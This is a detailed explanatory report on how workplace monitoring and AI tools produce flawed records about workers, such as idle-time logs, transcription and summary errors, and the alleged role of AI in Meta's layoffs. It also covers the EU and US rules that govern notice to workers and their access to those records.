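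Companies could also get around the ban by scoring agents on their customers' emotions. A company may detect that a caller is angry, for instance to help staff cope. If it then marks down agents whose callers sound angry, the ban may not apply, because the company has not inferred the agents' own emotions. The agents would still get lower scores when callers were angry about a late delivery or a wrong bill.

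The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that it is also unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber with a mood feature. The same article describes an earlier case under data protection law, in which the Hungarian authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank's AI analysis of employees' and customers' emotions breached the GDPR. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

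None of this helps most of the agents in the UK study, since Britain has no equivalent ban.

### What keystrokes and application logs miss

Monitoring software on a work computer can count keystrokes and mouse movements, log which application is open and capture the screen. The counts may be accurate, but the employer usually wants to know about effort or productivity, which the software has to infer.

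If a lawyer reads a printed contract for 90 minutes, the activity log looks the same as if they had gone home. An engineer who spends that time explaining a system to a new colleague also appears idle, like the Amazon trainer whose computer showed them doing nothing. High typing counts also mislead, because a programmer who writes 200 lines to work around a problem types more than one who finds a two-line fix. A programmer who delegates the task to an AI agent may hardly type at all.

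Some employers now also track how much AI their staff use, often in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. A token count measures consumption, so an employee can raise it with pointless requests.

Software makes a subtler error when it counts leave as working time. Suppose an employee completes 40 tasks a week but spends six weeks of a 13-week quarter on medical leave. Their 280 tasks average 40 a week over the seven weeks they worked, but only 21.5 over all 13. By the lower figure, they would rank below a colleague who completes 30 tasks a week and takes no leave. The record then makes the employee's leave look like poor work, even though every entry in it is accurate.

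### The lawsuit against Meta

Twenty-six employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, allege that something like this contributed to the loss of their jobs. They sued on 13 July 2026, after the company announced about 8,000 layoffs, roughly 10% of its workforce. All 26 had taken, requested or been approved for protected leave in the previous 24 months, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026).

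The complaint alleges that Meta scored, ranked and selected employees using internal systems that included an AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own documents and messages, dashboards of AI token use, and AI-assisted performance reviews. It also alleges that a monitoring programme captured keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages, emails and location data from company devices. According to The Next Web, the plaintiffs claim that an engineer announced the programme in a low-visibility internal post and that at least some teams saw no request for consent.

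The plaintiffs' central allegation is that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by somebody on protected leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*). They say the same of people whose disability reduces their output. Dividing the scores by weeks worked would correct for leave, but it would not help an employee whose disability slows their work.

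Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made its workforce decisions. Linh Doan, a director in its HR department, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists these as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan said that leave and disability played no part in selecting any of the plaintiffs.

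The two accounts conflict only in part. If AI-assisted reviews influenced the past ratings, as the plaintiffs' allegations suggest, managers could have made every selection themselves and still relied on AI-generated records. No court has decided whether that happened.

Judge William Orrick refused in July to halt the layoffs, although he found that the case raised serious questions. One obstacle, he wrote, was that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, 2026). But he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected four plaintiffs who held company-sponsored visas, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. On 24 August he said that the evidence so far did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. He also thought the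 claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026).

The plaintiffs, like most US workers, had agreed to resolve disputes through private arbitration instead of the courts. Arbitration rules out a class action. BNN Bloomberg explains that because it is also confidential, evidence that one employee uncovers about a faulty system may never reach the others. Each of the 26 plaintiffs may have to prove separately how the same software worked.

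### How generated text goes wrong

Managers also use AI to write about their staff. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* reports on an online survey of 1,342 US managers by Resume Builder, a CV-writing website. It found that 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those users, or about 61% of all the managers surveyed, said they consulted it for decisions about the people who report to them. Only a third of the managers using AI for such decisions had received formal training on what the tools can and cannot do. The survey doesn't show whether managers typically used AI to tidy up notes or to ask whom to lay off.

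Some employers limit how managers use AI in performance reviews. JPMorgan Chase lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations but not to assign performance scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). Managers still decide the rating, but a false sentence in the chatbot's text can influence their decision.

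Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given their instructions, the source material and what they have written so far. Usually the source makes the accurate continuation the likely one, but when it contains nothing on a point and the format requires an entry, the model may invent one that is fluent and plausible. For example, if a template for meeting notes has the heading "Actions agreed with employee" and nobody agreed on anything, the model may write that the employee promised to communicate better, because notes under such headings usually contain a similar promise.

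Software attributes words to the wrong speaker for a different reason. It cuts the audio into short segments, converts the voice in each into a list of numbers, and groups segments with similar numbers as one speaker. People who talk over each other, have similar voices or share a microphone can end up in the same group. The transcript may then have every word right but put an admission under the name of someone who never made it. This mistake is less likely when participants join a video call from separate devices, because the software can use the separate audio channels.

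Summaries also lose qualifications. "If the client is right, I missed an email" can become "missed a client email", and a witness who heard from a colleague that money was missing can be recorded as having seen that it was missing. The second error is especially dangerous in an investigation because it presents hearsay as first-hand evidence. In a performance review, a manager's note that someone "was late twice in March, child in hospital" might be summarised as "inconsistent punctuality". These errors are easy to miss because each sentence has some basis in the source.

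Human note-takers make all of these mistakes too, but they can sometimes remember what was said. A manager who pastes in an AI-generated summary may never have had any memory of that part of the conversation.

### Measured error rates

Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number of words actually spoken. Conditions matter a great deal. Nvidia's 2025 results for its speech recognition model Canary-Qwen show an error rate of about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings.

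The standard word error rate gives every word the same weight. Dropping the "not" from "I did not approve the payment" counts as one error, the same as dropping an "um". In a meeting of 6,000 words, that error raises the rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. The measure also ignores speaker labels, so a transcript that attributes a confession to the wrong person can get a perfect score.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and found that about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or false associations. They occurred more often for people whose speech contained longer silences, which are common in aphasia, a language disorder. The study tested 2023 versions of the software, so the 1% figure is not an estimate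 for current products. The link with silence is still a good reason to be suspicious of a sentence that appears in the middle of a long pause.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured an error similar to dropping a qualification by comparing 4,900 AI-written summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. Summaries from three of the ten models tested, including ChatGPT-4o, contained broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Changing "this worker was late twice" to "this worker is unpunctual" is the same kind of error as turning a finding about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general, though a scientific article is very different from a disciplinary meeting, and newer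 models may well do better.

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written notes, summaries or reviews in real personnel files are wrong. Such a study would need the files, the original recordings and the employees' accounts, and employers have little reason to provide them. Laboratory results show which errors happen but don't measure how many workers they affect.

Even a low error rate would add up, though. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a company's meeting notes contain a significant error, the errors are independent, and the notes include two sentences a week about a particular employee. Over 48 working weeks, the chance of at least one such error about that person is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%. Most of these errors would do no damage if nobody read the notes again, but an AI tool that drafts a performance review from the whole year's notes could repeat them in the review.

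### From a meeting note to a dismissal letter

In an invented case, Leila and Tom share a microphone at a project meeting. Tom says, "I forgot to send the client the safety notice, but I'll do it today," and sends it that afternoon. The transcription software attributes his statement to Leila.

| Document | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting note, March | "Leila forgot to send the client the safety notice." | The wrong person, and no mention of the prompt fix |
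| Annual review, November, which a chatbot drafts from the year's notes | "Leila has at times neglected client safety obligations, which she has acknowledged." | One lapse becomes a pattern, with a confession |
| Dismissal letter, January, which HR drafts from the review after Leila hands in a report late | "Despite earlier discussions about serious safety failings, your conduct has not improved." | The confession becomes a warning that nobody gave |

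Only the first mistake came from the audio. The chatbot that drafted the review and the HR officer who approved the letter each had a source for the claim. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that a flawed evaluation carries over into every later decision that relies on it. By January the file contains three documents that seem to support one another, but two of them just repeat the first.

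Leila may not see the note until after the dismissal, and the letter mentions neither the meeting nor the notice, so she has little to search for. As with the picker's 34 idle minutes, withdrawing the decision would leave in place the entries it was based on, so she needs the company to correct all three documents. The HR officer's signature, like the supervisor's on the picker's warning, does not settle whether human involvement was meaningful in the legal sense.

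Her best evidence would be the recording of the meeting, but the company may have deleted it after the software transcribed it. Without it, she needs Tom to remember one sentence from ten months earlier, or she needs the email he sent to the client on the afternoon of the meeting.

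## What workers are told about their records

If Leila had seen the meeting note in March, she could have cleared her name with one message to Tom. Her employer could have informed her at several points, and each kind of notice would have helped her to a different degree:

- A *system notice* informs workers that the company uses software to record or judge them.
- An *entry notice* informs one worker that something unfavourable has gone into their file.
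- A *decision notice* informs a worker that a decision, such as a warning or a dismissal, relied on such an entry.

A system notice ("we transcribe project meetings") would have given Leila nothing to object to, because the error had not happened yet. A decision notice would have come ten months after the meeting. An entry notice, which here could be a copy of the meeting note sent the same day, would have reached her while the company still had the audio and Tom still remembered what he said.

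Workers who are told about a record late may be unable to check it, because companies delete the underlying evidence on a schedule. Suppose a warehouse keeps raw scan logs for 31 days, as Amazon did in France, and reviews idle time at the end of each 91-day quarter. By the day of the review, it has deleted the logs for the first 60 days, so a picker can check only the entries from the last 31.

When an entry leads immediately to a decision, a good decision notice is as useful as an entry notice. For example, a courier locked out at once by a failed selfie check can still photograph the bad lighting that caused the failure. A decision notice is less useful than an entry notice when entries accumulate before anyone acts on them, as idle minutes, low call scores and remarks in meeting notes do.

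A prompt notice can also stop an error from growing. If the hypothetical picker's scanner had buzzed at 10:15 to warn that nobody was logged in, the gap would have been about three minutes instead of 34. But a picker who gets alerts for every short pause will soon ignore them or feel hounded by them. A list at the end of each shift, limited to entries that could count against the worker, would avoid most of this problem.

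### What European law requires

The main EU rules on informing workers do not clearly require a company to tell workers when an entry is added to their records. Most of the rules require a description of the system, and they differ in whom the company must inform, when, and in how much detail.

| Provision | Whom the company must inform | What it must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 13 | People from whom it collects personal data | Purposes, recipients, storage period, rights, any solely automated decisions and their logic | When it collects the data |
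| GDPR Article 14 | People whose data it gets in some other way | Much the same, plus the categories of data and their source | Within a month at most |
| AI Act Article 26(7) | Affected workers and their representatives | That it will use a high-risk system on them | Before use at the workplace |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | Anyone about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | That they are subject to the system | No stated deadline |
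| Platform Work Directive Article 9 | Platform workers, including the self-employed, and workers' representatives | Data monitored, types of decision, main parameters and their weight, grounds for suspension | To workers by the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |

Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects by observing someone, so it applies to the picker's scans. Article 14 covers a passenger's complaint about a driver. It probably also covers the idle time that software computes from the scans, because in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 14 to data that a Hungarian authority had itself generated for Covid certificates.

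Article 14 of the GDPR, despite its one-month limit, falls short of a duty to notify workers of each new entry in their records. The company must disclose the category of data and its source, but not the content, and it need not repeat what the person already knows. A platform whose privacy policy mentions passengers' safety reports will argue that every driver has had this information since signing up. If that argument succeeds, the platform would not have to tell a driver that a passenger had reported them as drunk. Even if it did, a month would often be too long, because many dashcams record over old footage within days.

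The AI Act requires even less detail. An employer could meet the wording of Article 26(7) with a short announcement, although a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests including the system's purpose and the types of decisions it makes. Article 26(11) is useful mainly for self-employed couriers, whose platform may not count as their employer. Neither duty applies until December 2027.

Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive is the most demanding of these disclosure rules. A courier should learn by the first day, for example, that late deliveries affect the allocation of work more than ratings do, and that repeated identity mismatches are a ground for suspension. The courier then at least knows which errors to watch for. The directive also requires a decision notice that gives written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Until it makes a decision that requires a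 notice, a platform can keep a fraud flag on file for months without telling the courier. Most EU states have not yet put these rules into national law.

### California's rules

California has adopted two sets of rules that would give workers notice, but employers do not yet have to comply with either. The first, from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It is part of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

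The CPPA's rules on automated decision-making require businesses to give notice before using the technology. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the notice must cover the technology's purpose, how it produces a decision, the right to see the data, protection from retaliation, and how to opt out. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a business can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The notice must then describe the appeal.

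Many workers will never receive a notice. California's rules on automated decisionmaking generally cover only medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to the employment law firm Littler, and the California Privacy Protection Agency confirmed in its replies to public comments that they apply only to decisions without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have authority to change the decision. A supervisor who approves the output without considering it would not meet that standard, but a worker can't easily find out whether that happened.

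The second set is a state law, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, it will require a decision notice when an employer "primarily" relied on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The law covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

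The text of the law, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), sets out what the employer must write. The employer would have to tell the picker that it relied mainly on an automated system to issue the warning, that a person reviewed and corroborated the system's output, whom to contact, that the picker may ask for a description of their data, and that the employer may not retaliate. It could leave out the date, the 34 minutes and the scanner. To find the error, the picker would have to ask for the description, and even that may be too general. Earlier drafts gave workers the right to a copy of the last 12 months of the data used, but the final law requires only "a meaningful, objective description", which might be no more than "your idle-time records for October".

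The notice requirement covers only employers that rely "primarily" on the software, so an employer that considers it only one factor among several need not send a notice. If a case reaches a court or an agency and someone shows that the employer used the software, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. But a worker who never got a notice may not think to check whether the software was used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

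SB 947 also doesn't require employers to warn workers about entries that have not yet led to discipline. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. Under the new law, her employer would have to give her a notice if it disciplined or dismissed her mainly because of such scores, but not each time she received a low one.

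An earlier California bill, *CA SB7*, would have gone further by requiring written notice that a system was in use and by covering independent contractors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025, partly over notification requirements he called "unfocused", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026) describes SB 947 as a narrower version with revised notices, written in response to that veto. During 2026, the legislature also removed deactivations and independent contractors from SB 947's notice duty, so drivers whom an app lawfully treats as contractors will get no notice under it.

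The objection to unfocused notices is partly right, since few people would read a separate announcement for every scheduling tool. An entry notice is more focused because it goes to one person about one event, but neither set of California rules includes it. The privacy agency once planned to make businesses remind people, after an adverse decision, of their right of access. Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, asked the agency to restore that reminder, but Littler's list of duties in the final rules does not include it.

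Complying with one set of rules may also remove a protection under the other. SB 947 requires a person to corroborate any discipline that relies mainly on software. If that person's work meets the privacy agency's standard for human involvement, the employer no longer has to give workers a system notice for those decisions. Some workers would then first learn of the software when they receive a disciplinary warning.

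### What workers hear in practice

Workers often find out about records and tracking by accident. This happened to the Amazon employee who had supposedly taken an hour-long break and, according to the plaintiffs, to some of Meta's staff.

Kumar and Narayanan heard similar accounts in India. They interviewed gig workers in the Delhi region and Bengaluru, mostly in person, and spoke by video with a second group that included platform executives, researchers and union representatives. Some in the second group said some platforms track workers' locations while the app is off or check which rival apps they use, often without clear consent. One said that platforms sometimes deactivate workers without explanation, in some cases after they had protested about conditions. These claims are second-hand, and Kumar and Narayanan didn't check them against the platforms' data. One author has some inside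 knowledge from working for an Indian platform, but that isn't enough to confirm the claims.

The workers' accounts show that they knew little about who or what was judging them. Many believed that people made the decisions about orders and pay, and named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore". One doubted that workers would understand the mathematics even if a company explained it. That is a reason to tell them about particular events, which they can understand without mathematics. For example, one worker sent a selfie in the company T-shirt, and the platform penalised him for not wearing it. He needed the platform to attach the photo to the penalty, not to explain how the image software worked.

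Putting information somewhere in the app may not be enough either. Another worker had never opened the tabs that showed his acceptance rate and on-time deliveries. If a fraud flag appeared only on such a page, the platform could truthfully say that the worker had access to it even if the worker didn't know about it.

### Two designs for a better notice

Kumar and Narayanan list the one-line "policy violation" banner among unfair practices. It comes without evidence, and the appeal form is often hidden several taps away. They propose replacing it with a "Deactivation Card", a single screen that would show the clause the worker allegedly broke, time-stamped evidence with sensitive details blurred, and a "Start Appeal" button. The button would lead to a list of the proof required, a way to upload it, and a tracker showing when to expect a decision.

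Their mock-up concerns a selfie mismatch at 14:22 on a numbered order. The courier sees the photo, has 48 hours to appeal, and can expect an answer within 24 to 72 hours. This is much better than a banner, because a courier who sees a dark or blurred picture knows at once what went wrong. But the suspension also lasts 72 hours, so even a courier who appeals promptly could win just as it ends. The mock-up also describes earnings as "unaffected", which seems unlikely when the courier can't take orders for three days.

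Kumar and Narayanan also sketch a "data ledger" of what the app collected in the past 24 hours, which is closer to an entry notice. Their example lists 312 location readings, a selfie and two call logs, and has a button to request a review. The ledger would expose hidden tracking, but it would reveal a false fraud flag only if the platform listed its inferences along with the raw data. The study reports no trial of the card or the ledger, so it doesn't show whether they would get more errors corrected.

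*Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the privacy charity Privacy International, recommends that companies attach specific, personal reasons to every algorithmic decision, along with a human contact and a way to ask for review. For example, a courier should be told how many deliveries the company expected on a given date and how many it recorded, instead of being told they were slow.

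When a worker fails a selfie check, the charity wants the platform to disclose the photo it compared the selfie with, the match percentage, the percentage required and the worker's past results. This information would help a courier whose profile photo is ten years old, because a long run of scores just above the required percentage suggests a poor reference photo, while one sudden drop suggests a bad selfie or a different person.

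Another recommendation is that a platform that suspends someone for faking a GPS position should disclose whether other workers in the area also reported location problems. If twenty couriers had the same fault on the same afternoon, that would probably point to the app or the network, but no single courier could gather that evidence because each sees only the accusation against them.

In Privacy International's example of poor practice, a fraud system rates a driver "medium risk" after four failed trips and "high risk" after three more. The platform notifies the driver only after the second rating, with a text message that they have exceeded the local fraud threshold, along with the percentage of workers in the same category. The message does not list the seven failed trips or the reasons they failed. If the platform had listed the first four trips when it made the medium rating, the driver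 could have explained them before the other three.

### When a platform has a reason to withhold details

Platforms can have good reasons to withhold some details. A driver who knows which passenger complained may also know where that passenger lives. A detailed account of how a fraud check works would help people evade it.

A platform can usually tell a worker something about a complaint without identifying the complainant. Suppose a driver makes 15 trips on Friday evening and one passenger reports a smell of alcohol. Naming the trip would probably identify the passenger, but the platform can disclose only the allegation and the evening. The driver can then save the dashcam footage of the whole shift and, if told soon enough, take a breath test. The platform can match the footage to the trip. This works less well when the driver's defence depends on the particular journey, such as when the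 passenger selected the wrong trip from a list. Someone at the platform then has to check the trip data on the driver's behalf.

SB 947 requires employers to provide a description of a worker's data, with the personal information of customers and colleagues removed. Removing names may not be enough to hide someone's identity. For example, a report of an argument over a wheelchair may still identify the passenger.

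When a fraud check rejects a courier's selfie, showing the courier that photo gives an impostor almost no new information, since whoever took it has already seen it. Disclosing the exact match percentage is riskier, because an impostor who gets a new score after every attempt can keep adjusting the picture until it passes. Privacy International's proposal would be safer if platforms gave the score in broad bands during repeated attempts and released exact figures only to someone reviewing the case.

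A platform may also want to watch a suspected group of rented accounts before alerting anyone. Article 14 of the GDPR can justify this delay, since it allows an organisation to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. This justification is much weaker once the platform has locked the account, because the lockout alerts the suspect. After that, withholding details of the alleged event mostly harms people who don't know what they are accused of.

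Businesses also invoke trade secrets, and Consumer Reports asked California's regulator to remove trade secret protection from both the system notice and the right of access. A formula for ranking drivers may be a trade secret, but the time when one driver's phone lost its signal hardly is. Neither trade secrets nor the safety of complainants explains why a warehouse would hide 34 idle minutes from the picker, or why Leila's employer would not show her a note of a meeting she attended.

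### Two notices of the same event

Take the driver from the earlier example who travelled nine kilometres instead of six because a bridge was closed. A typical bad notice might read:

> We have restricted your account because of a policy violation. We take the integrity of our platform seriously. Please review our Community Guidelines.

The driver can't tell whether this is about a route, a selfie or a passenger. An honest reply would have to cover every trip of the past few weeks, and most drivers would probably send a general protest that a reviewer could reject in seconds.

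The platform could instead have written on the evening of the trip, before restricting anything:

> Our software marked your 18:10 trip today, from the station to the hospital, as a possible detour. It recorded 9 km, against an estimate of 6 km. The map is below. This mark is on your file, but we have taken no action on your account. If you had a reason for the route, such as a closed road, you can press "Explain this trip" within 14 days. A member of staff will read your reply and answer within three days. We will keep the location data until the matter is settled.

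The driver can now send the city's closure notice while it is still online. The 14-day period is invented, but Seattle requires platforms to give the same notice before most deactivations. The message leaves out how many detours lead to a suspension and how much extra distance the software allows, so a dishonest driver learns little beyond that the platform compares routes, which any driver could guess.

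## How workers obtain their records and the reasons for decisions

A driver who gets only a vague message about a policy violation can ask the platform for the trip data and the detour flag. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, and to information such as where the data came from, who has received it and how long the organisation will keep it. A formal request for these is called an access request. For some automated decisions, the organisation must also explain how its software reached the result.

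### An access request, step by step

Suppose the warehouse picker receives the warning for 34 idle minutes ten days after the shift and sends an access request the same day. The request is free, and the picker does not have to use a special form or give a reason.

The employer may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. Proving identity is rarely a problem for an employee with a badge, but it can be for a courier who is locked out of the app and can't use the request form inside it. If the lockout followed a failed selfie check, the platform already suspects that somebody else was using the account, so it has a plausible reason to ask for more documents.

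The employer must answer within a month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex, but it must tell the picker about the extension within the first month. If the warehouse deletes raw logs after 31 days, the logs from the picker's shift will be gone about nine days before the one-month deadline. The picker should therefore ask the employer to keep them. Article 18 of the GDPR supports this request because it lets people have data preserved when they need it for a legal claim.

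Workers can request their personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this definition broadly. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a worker can ask for raw measurements and also for opinions and inferences, such as a fraud score or the sentence in Leila's review about neglected safety obligations.

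The scans that would clear the picker are harder to obtain because the system did not link them to anyone. If the employer searches its database for the picker's login, it will correctly report that there were no scans between 10:12 and 10:46. The scans are still the picker's personal data if someone can link them to the picker, for instance through the scanner's serial number and the list of items on the route. Article 11 of the GDPR lets people supply extra information to make that link. The picker should therefore ask for every scan from that scanner between 10:12 and 10:46, not just for "my scans".

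In 2023 the Court held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, and that an organisation must provide extracts or whole documents where people need them to exercise their rights. If Leila's employer sent her only a line reading "client safety: negative", she could insist on seeing the meeting note it was based on.

Many records contain data about other people, and giving the worker a copy must not harm their rights. Usually the employer should redact that data rather than refuse the copy. Leila's employer could black out a colleague's remark about an illness, but it would have no good reason to hide the sentence about the safety notice, which the note attributes to her although Tom said it.

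Workers may also want to know who has handled their records, especially since Amazon employees said managers sometimes edit them. In another 2023 case, the Court held that a man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank could learn when and why staff had looked at his data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. The ruling concerned looking at data, but the same reasoning should let a picker ask when and why someone changed an entry.

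An employer can refuse a request, or charge for it, if the employer can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The employer cannot refuse or charge just because the worker wants evidence for a dispute. The Court ruled in 2023 that a dentist had to give a patient a free first copy of the treatment records even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim.

An employer that refuses a request must give its reasons within a month and inform the worker of the right to complain. The worker can then complain to the data protection authority for free or go to court. Incomplete answers are harder to challenge than refusals because the worker may not know what is missing. According to *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025), Uber included telematics data, which describes how a vehicle moves, in its replies to drivers in 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. The drivers couldn't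 tell whether Uber had stopped collecting the data or only stopped disclosing it.

### What a company must explain about an automated decision

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not be able to pay.

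The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

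Consider three answers that a platform might give a courier whom it suspended over a fraud score:

- It sends the equation that produces the score.
- It explains that it considers "factors such as cancellations and location data".
- It writes that the score was 0.83, that it suspends accounts at 0.80, and that without two cancellations on 3 May the score would have been 0.71.

Only the third would probably satisfy the Court. The second resembles what the ride-hailing company Ola told drivers about how it allocates work. As Dubal recounts, Ola listed factors "such as" a driver's cancellation history, the car's fuel type and a fraud probability score, without giving their weights. A driver could not tell from such a list how the software had used their own data.

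The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues do not consider enough to overturn a decision. Such an explanation can still help a worker who recognises a false input. If the courier was in hospital on 3 May and accepted no trips, the third answer shows which entries to dispute.

The ruling also changed how companies can invoke trade secrets. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that a national law may not impose such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The company no longer has the final say, but the worker first has to bring a complaint or a lawsuit. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected Uber's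 and Ola's trade secret arguments in 2023.

An employer may also reply that the duty to explain does not apply because a person made the decision. The picker's supervisor signed the warning, so the picker might not be entitled to the logic behind it. The right to a copy of the data does not depend on who made the decision, so it is safer to ask for the copy first.

### The AI Act and American quota laws

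The AI Act and several US state laws add further rights, each with a different gap.

| Law | What a worker can request | What the worker may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | A copy of personal data and, for automated decisions, the logic | The logic behind a decision that a person made |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The underlying data |
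| California's warehouse quota law | A description of each quota and 90 days of the worker's own speed data | Data on colleagues |
| New York's warehouse quota law | Quotas, the worker's own speed data and six months of combined data on similar colleagues | Scans that the system attributed to nobody |

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, it also applies when a manager makes the final decision, so an employee whose manager relied on an AI-generated performance score could use it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it did postpone the chapter with the rules for which systems count as high-risk, so workers probably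 can't use the article before December 2027.

The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and employers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law or another law provides otherwise. The logs are meant to help companies and regulators trace faults, and the Act gives workers no right to see them. A worker can still use an access request to obtain any personal data in the logs. Six months would be too short for Leila, who was dismissed ten months after the meeting.

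California's quota law, AB 701, has applied since 2022 to employers with large warehouses. Pedrazzi explains in *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management* that the law requires these employers to disclose quotas and bans quotas that stop workers from taking legally required breaks. Employees who believe that a quota has made them miss a break or put their safety at risk can request their speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide it. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

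In New York, workers can request their data without first suspecting a violation. The state's definition of speed data includes time the employer has categorised as not performing tasks, so a New York picker would see the 34 idle minutes but not the unattributed scans. The combined data on colleagues could show that everyone slowed down when the conveyor jammed, but only if the employer breaks it down by the hour, because a six-month average would hide the slowdown.

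These rights also depend on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and evaluated workers relative to the performance of the whole site's team. A worker can fall behind a moving average as easily as behind a fixed number, so exempting such comparisons would remove much of the law's value.

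### What requests have yielded

The longest-running campaign of access requests by platform workers grew out of a dispute over one driver's record. James Farrar and a colleague sued Uber in Britain in 2016 for treating them as self-employed. Dubal describes how Uber argued that Farrar was free to run his own business by citing data from one week in which he worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the trips it offered him. Farrar then found the document Uber had given him when he joined, which described 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour as productive, and he had completed far more than that. The refusal rate may have been accurate, but it was a misleading measure of how hard he worked.

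Farrar later founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes access requests on behalf of platform workers. Some of its requests about dismissals and fraud flags got people their jobs back, though the organisation describes the work as "extremely time consuming and capacity intensive". Dubal doesn't report how many workers got their jobs back or how many requests failed, so these cases show that access can help reverse a decision but not how often it does.

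*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data from such requests to examine how Uber's pay changed after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. The study, conducted with Worker Info Exchange, analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had let the organisation request their data. Before dynamic pricing, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare. Now the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently, and the app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid.

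The replies to the access requests included the passenger's fare, but it was hard to use. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files with no identifier connecting payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. A field called "original fare" matched what passengers paid until February 2022, then apparently stopped doing so for about a year. A driver who assumed the field still showed the passenger's payment would have miscalculated Uber's share for that year, and the researchers had to exclude the period from this part of the analysis.

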